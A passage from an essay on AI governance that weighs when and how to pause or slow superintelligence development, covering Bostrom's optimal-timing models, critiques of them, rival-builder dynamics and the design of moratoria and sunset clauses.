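A legitimate decision may also be valuable in itself, for instance because people who bear the risk have a right to a say. If that is worth 10 in the example, a one-in-ten chance of learning justifies a delay that costs up to 16 instead of 6, even if the vote only confirms what the government would have done. People who value legitimacy only for its good results would add nothing. The 10 does not apply to a slowdown that companies agree among themselves, because no accountable body made the decision.

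### Rivals and wrong answers

The example has only one builder. Suppose there is also a less careful rival, with an even chance of building during the wait and a 70 per cent chance of success if it does. Waiting is then worth 50 if the rival holds off and −20 if it builds, or 15 on average. That is less than the 20 from building now, even if nothing is lost through the delay itself.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a halt by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). In response, the paper presents a model in which a moratorium can serve each country's own interest if the harm from losing control of the system exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The paper considers the room for such an agreement limited but growing.

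A leading country may be able to wait for a while on its own. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leader's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

The public may also settle on a wrong answer. If its verdict is right with probability *v* and the government obeys it, waiting is worth 140*v* − 60. That is 66 if the public is right 90 per cent of the time, and 24, barely better than building now, if it is right 60 per cent of the time. Below about 57 per cent, the government would do better not to ask. This calculation treats a mistaken refusal as permanent. If people can reconsider, a mistaken refusal only lengthens the delay, so an overcautious public does less harm than an overconfident one.

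### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that long delays are usually a mistake for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

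His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it would still lengthen the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

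A second model lets safety research reduce the risk during a wait. The best wait, in years, is

(1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*) / (*m* − *n*)]

where *p* is the risk today, *s* is the rate at which research reduces it (about 0.69 if the risk halves every year), *m* is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *n* is the rate after success (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these waits:

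| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait isn't worthwhile when research is very slow, because it achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, or when research is very fast, because most of the work is soon finished. Bostrom's later models give different waiting times but show the same pattern. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and expecting a much better life after success shortens it.

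He also expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study that system directly. His advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. The public would get its best evidence late and have very little time to use it. A legislature that followed his advice would have to hold its debates and draft its rules while companies were still building the system.

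Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. Chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. He also thinks people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

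### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never mentions consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter similarly complained that its surgery comparison ignored the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision" and that his analysis could inform it. On that reading, his calculations can inform a public decision but not replace one.

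Häggström also criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive now. Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work, but this omission matters a great deal. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), concludes that it is surprisingly easy for a risk of a few per cent to be a rational gamble for humanity, which is far below 97 per cent. Its model also suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a few ageing executives.

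Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this could considerably postpone the best date for building it, perhaps by decades. The pseudonymous commenter DaystarEld points out that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical advances are, although he models the progress of safety research in detail.

The timing formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which among eight billion people would mean 200 million deaths. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most of the other deaths in his model would happen decades later, because much of the world's population is young. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to about ten years. If the risk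 halves every year, the best wait grows from 2.6 years to about four. Even a fairly slow legislature could pass a law in that time.

### Four forms of slowdown

| Form | If nobody decides anything | Room for deliberation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Development resumes on the date | A known period, so hearings and assemblies can have a timetable | Opponents only have to wait |
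| Renewal by vote | Development resumes unless legislators extend the halt | Repeated debates, each with newer evidence | Lobbyists can prepare for each vote, and renewal can become a habit |
| Release on a stated condition | The halt continues | As long as it takes to meet the condition | A vague condition can turn a pause into a permanent ban |
| Slower pace without a halt | Development continues slowly | Continuous, and people can try each new system | No deadline forces a decision |

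A law cannot guarantee both a deadline and a level of safety unless lawmakers know how quickly safety research will progress. Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. A regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1 per cent and gives a company at most 30 months to develop its model, a year longer than it would take at full speed. To meet the limit, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17 months, even with all the company's computing power. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months and the company would miss the deadline. A law that guaranteed both an end date and a settled public opinion would have the same problem.

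Setting conditions for development seems to fit how many people think about superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports Future of Life Institute polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But someone has to define "demonstrably". In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20 per cent chance of failing each safety test, so it would pass one test four times in five and three in a row about half the time. A technical condition also gives the public no part in the decision unless the law requires a vote as well.

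*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for slowing a technology without halting it. In the model, people learn about a technology by using it more widely and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far a company can expand the technology in each period, and the regulator changes the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But their regulator already knows what society wants, which is what public deliberation is meant to find out.

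### When time runs out

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. If legislators cannot agree on whether to extend a halt on AI development, development can resume if the law has a sunset clause. Otherwise, the halt continues.

In the example, if the government learns nothing by waiting, resuming development is worth 20 and a permanent ban is worth 0, so the halt should expire. If the chance of success were 70 per cent, resuming would be worth −20 and the halt should stay in place. People who disagree about the odds will therefore disagree about the sunset clause, and whichever side the clause favours will have a reason to avoid a vote.

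A halt without an end date can be prolonged indefinitely. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water each time. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another delay, and their successors may find new reasons to delay. Setting an end date does not necessarily prevent this. Switzerland has extended its moratorium on GM crops five times.

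Legislators could make inaction unattractive to both sides. At the end of a two-year halt, for example, the law could automatically impose a strict limit on the pace of development, instead of lifting all restrictions or continuing the ban. Companies that wanted to go faster and campaigners who wanted a longer halt would then both need a vote. The law could also require an independent report six months before the halt ends, so that legislators had something to vote on. Britain's emergency surveillance law required such a report well before it expired.
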